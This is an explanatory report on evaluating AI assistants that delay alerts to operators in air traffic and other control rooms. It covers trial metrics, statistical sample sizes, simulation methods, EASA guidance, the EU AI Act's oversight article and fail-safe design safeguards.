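An average could hide all of this, including the emergencies that people had started to overlook. If every prediction produced one of the two extremes, a gain of 60% or a loss of 108%, average performance would improve as long as more than about 64% of the predictions were good.

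Nearly all the participants were students, and the experiment did not test the timing of alerts, so the percentages don't apply to a control room. But the same danger probably exists there. If an assistant marks a second conflict as "can wait", a controller may accept that label even when the aircraft on the screen show that it is wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, so using only senior controllers would not solve the problem.

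They recommend testing people and AI together, and looking separately at cases in which the AI does well, struggles and fails. For a deferral system, this means including runs with deliberate software errors, such as treating a pause as the end of a readback or holding back an alert about a conflict that has become urgent. They also warn against relying on patching each failure found in testing, because every test misses some failures and a patch can introduce new ones. It is more useful to measure whether operators notice the mistake and recover in time.

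### What a trial of deferral should measure

| Measure | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts delivered too late | How many reach the operator after the latest safe alert time | Waits that left too little time, even if nothing went wrong |
| Errors in the interrupted task | Skipped or repeated steps, wrong readbacks that nobody caught | Whether waiting prevents the errors that justify it |
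| Time to resume | Resumption lag, and the time until the operator has caught up | Slow recovery that could delay the next decision |
| Awareness of held items | Answers to questions about what is waiting and how urgent it is | Whether operators have a false picture of the situation |
| Workload | Ratings, and performance on the operator's other tasks | Extra work from supervising the queue |

The first measure needs a definition of "too late" that doesn't depend on how things turned out. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a "Last Time To Decide" for operators of power grids, railways and air traffic, which is the deadline minus the time an action takes to take effect. When a power line overloads, for example, the operator must act early enough to prevent an automatic disconnection. The latest safe time for an alert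 is earlier still, because the operator also needs time to notice it and decide what to do.

Researchers can calculate this limit for every conflict in a trial and count each alert that comes after it as a failure, even if a colleague or a lucky turn resolved the conflict. Late alerts are far more common than accidents, so researchers can measure how often they occur in a trial of practical size.

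Response time should be measured from when the condition arises. Suppose a controller takes 12 seconds to act on an alert issued as soon as a conflict begins, but only 5 seconds to act on one that the software held for 15 seconds. Deferral looks more than twice as fast when timed from the alert, but the controller acted 20 seconds after the conflict began instead of 12. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a protocol for testing an AI system in a simulated ambulance service, separates time to recognition from time to action. A deferral trial could do the same, since waiting delays recognition but may speed up the action that follows.

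A trial should compare well-timed alerts with immediate ones, and with alerts given at random moments after similar delays. Without the random alerts, researchers can't tell whether any benefit comes from the software's choice of timing or just from having fewer or later alerts. The posture alerts in *ErgoAssist* had this problem.

### Why fewer alerts or happier users prove little

When false alarms are common, almost any way of removing alerts looks good. Suppose a program deleted half of the 10,094 alerts in the first example at random. More than 99% of the deleted alerts would be false, and the control room would be much quieter, but the program would also delete about 47 of the 95 true alerts.

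Users could easily prefer that system, because they would notice every interruption it spared them but very few of the dangers it did not report. People also judge their own performance badly. Morey, Rayo and Woods cite a 2025 study by METR, an AI research organisation, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The naval operators who tested HAIL likewise felt more aware of the battle, although their measured awareness had not significantly improved.

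Operator satisfaction is still worth measuring, because operators may switch off a system they hate. But it isn't a substitute for counting late alerts.

### The 30,000-deferral problem

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 deferral in 10,000 does harm. If each deferral has a probability p of doing harm, the chance that n independent deferrals all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. A trial succeeds if this chance would be no more than 5% for a system exactly at the limit:

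(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The trial therefore needs about 30,000 deferrals, none of them harmful. As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the harm rate gives the same answer. A control room that deferred 20 alerts a day would need just over four years to reach that number.

If one deferral caused harm, the total needed would rise to about 47,400. Even a system with a true harm rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 deferrals without harm.

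The deferrals also have to be independent, which they rarely are. Twenty deferrals on one stormy afternoon share the same traffic, the same controller and perhaps the same faulty estimate of workload, so they count as fewer than twenty independent deferrals. Staff must also recognise harm when it happens. If they notice only half of the harmful cases, the trial needs 60,000 clean deferrals.

Even this standard may be too weak. If a hundred sectors each deferred 20 alerts a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow one harmful deferral every five days. Most would presumably be minor, such as a late instruction that made an aircraft burn extra fuel, but a designer would have to show that.

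The calculation also leaves out the harm from alerting immediately, which is the reason for deferring. Comparing the two harms is even harder. If deferral does harm once in 10,000 alerts and immediate alerting does harm twice in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 alerts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Simulation, recorded traffic and silent trials

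In a simulator, researchers can include a rare event, such as a second conflict during a readback, in every session instead of waiting months for one. They can also split the path to harm into steps and test each one separately. Suppose 1 deferred alert in 100 comes too late, nobody else notices the problem in 1 in 10 of those cases, and 1 in 10 of the unnoticed problems does harm. Then 1 deferred alert in 10,000 leads to harm. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in 10 takes 29.

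Researchers must measure each step in the conditions that the previous one creates. Alerts are most likely to be late in heavy traffic, when colleagues are also least likely to notice a problem. Measuring colleagues' vigilance in a quiet session would therefore make the system look much safer than it is. Simulator studies can also overstate vigilance, because operators expect something to go wrong.

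Replaying recorded traffic gets closer to real conditions. Researchers can run the software on months of radar and radio recordings and count the alerts it would have held past the latest safe time. Testing 30,000 deferrals this way is realistic, as the ACAS X team's collection of over 100,000 recorded encounters suggests. But the controllers in the recordings were responding to the alerts they actually got, so once the software would have held one back, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Replay is good for finding late alerts and false alarms, but it can't show whether waiting prevented a readback error.

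In a silent trial, the software runs on live data but operators never see its decisions. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, finds that such trials can show how well a model performs locally and whether it does worse for some groups. Once a predictive model drives action, researchers generally need methods that can separate its effects from other causes. For a controller's assistant, a silent trial could show whether the software recognises the end of a readback equally well on day and night shifts and for controllers with different habits. The trial couldn't reveal the kind of misplaced trust that Morey, Rayo and Woods found, because nobody would be using the output.

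The best next step is probably a live trial limited to advisories, in which the software delivers each one either immediately or after a short delay, chosen at random. Random assignment would show whether the delay itself reduces errors, and the low urgency of advisories would limit the harm. The trial would not establish that cautions can wait, because they come with tighter deadlines and heavier workloads.

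### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules on AI. It published its first proposal, a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the decision on the first set of specifications for 2027.

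Until then, developers have EASA's concept papers as guidance. The second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. A draft third issue (EASA, 2026), open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to advanced automation that may run with nobody present.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA says developers need to define their system's purpose and limits and provide evidence that covers normal, abnormal and unusual conditions. They also need to monitor the system in service for declining performance and unexpected behaviour. The human role must be workable and include training, alerting, override and recovery. EASA adds that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal operations.

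EASA's levels of AI don't make it entirely clear where a deferral system belongs. Level 1 systems help people acquire information and make decisions. Level 2 systems make decisions or take actions automatically under human oversight. An assistant that holds alerts is closer to Level 2, because it automatically decides what the controller knows and when, though it may look like Level 1 because it never instructs an aircraft. Treating it as Level 2 seems safer. Kairós Aeroespacial says of its AI system for cockpit decisions that "The pilot remains the decision-maker", and the same could be said of a deferral system that withheld the fact that would have changed the decision.

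None of this replaces the existing rules on flight-deck alerts, such as those behind the FAA's guidance. EASA's plan also includes a new task to bring the alerting systems of already certified large aeroplanes up to its own standard for crew alerts, as far as possible.

### The human-oversight article of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect when it malfunctions, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, and override or stop it. A controller can't override a decision to hold an alert without knowing about it, so a system that hid its held alerts would be hard to reconcile with the article.

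Article 14 applies to aviation indirectly. The Act leaves certified aviation products to aviation law, and EASA presents its proposed specifications as the response to the part of the Act that contains the article. An aircraft maker or air traffic service will therefore mostly meet these requirements through EASA's rules. The Act doesn't cover AI built solely for military use, such as a warship's alerting system.

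The AI Act's application dates have also changed. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. It changes the EU's basic aviation regulation as well as the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. From that date, Article 14 would apply directly to a deferral system used as a safety component in an electricity control room. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028.

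Morey, Rayo and Woods criticise Article 14 for requiring oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's judgement. The article does mention over-reliance, but knowing about it might not have helped the nurses, who couldn't tell which predictions were wrong. Compliance with the article would therefore be weak evidence that a deferral system is safe.

### Safeguards for a system that waits

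A maximum delay limits the damage from a wrong estimate only if it works when the estimating software fails. One way to ensure this is to have a simple, separate timer that gives every alert immediately unless the deferral software sends a hold and renews it every second. If the software crashed, the alert would sound within a second, whereas a crash would silence the alert if the software had to release it. The timer would also reject any renewal after the latest safe alert time.

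The hold should also end if the radio feed is lost, a sensor is loose or the task phase is unknown. This could release several alerts together when something has already gone wrong, so the system should give them in order of urgency and leave advisories in the queue.

A visible queue lets operators see which alerts are waiting and open them early. Since the red bar overwhelmed everything else on the nurses' screens, the queue should probably show facts, such as which aircraft are involved and how many seconds remain, without a prominent label like "low risk". The queue is a weak safeguard by itself because busy people may not look at it. Honeywell's participants, for example, ignored their diverted texts.

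The system should log every alert it holds or blocks. Each entry should record when the condition arose, the software's estimate of what the operator was doing, its confidence in that estimate, when the alert came (if it did) and what the operator did next. Without these records, nobody could count late alerts or explain after an accident why a warning had not sounded.

The log can also trigger a return to immediate alerts. Suppose the operator of the system agrees in advance to stop deferring if more than two of the first 1,000 deferred alerts come too late. If the true rate is 5 in 1,000, this rule has about an 88% chance of stopping the trial. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of stopping the trial needlessly is about 8%.
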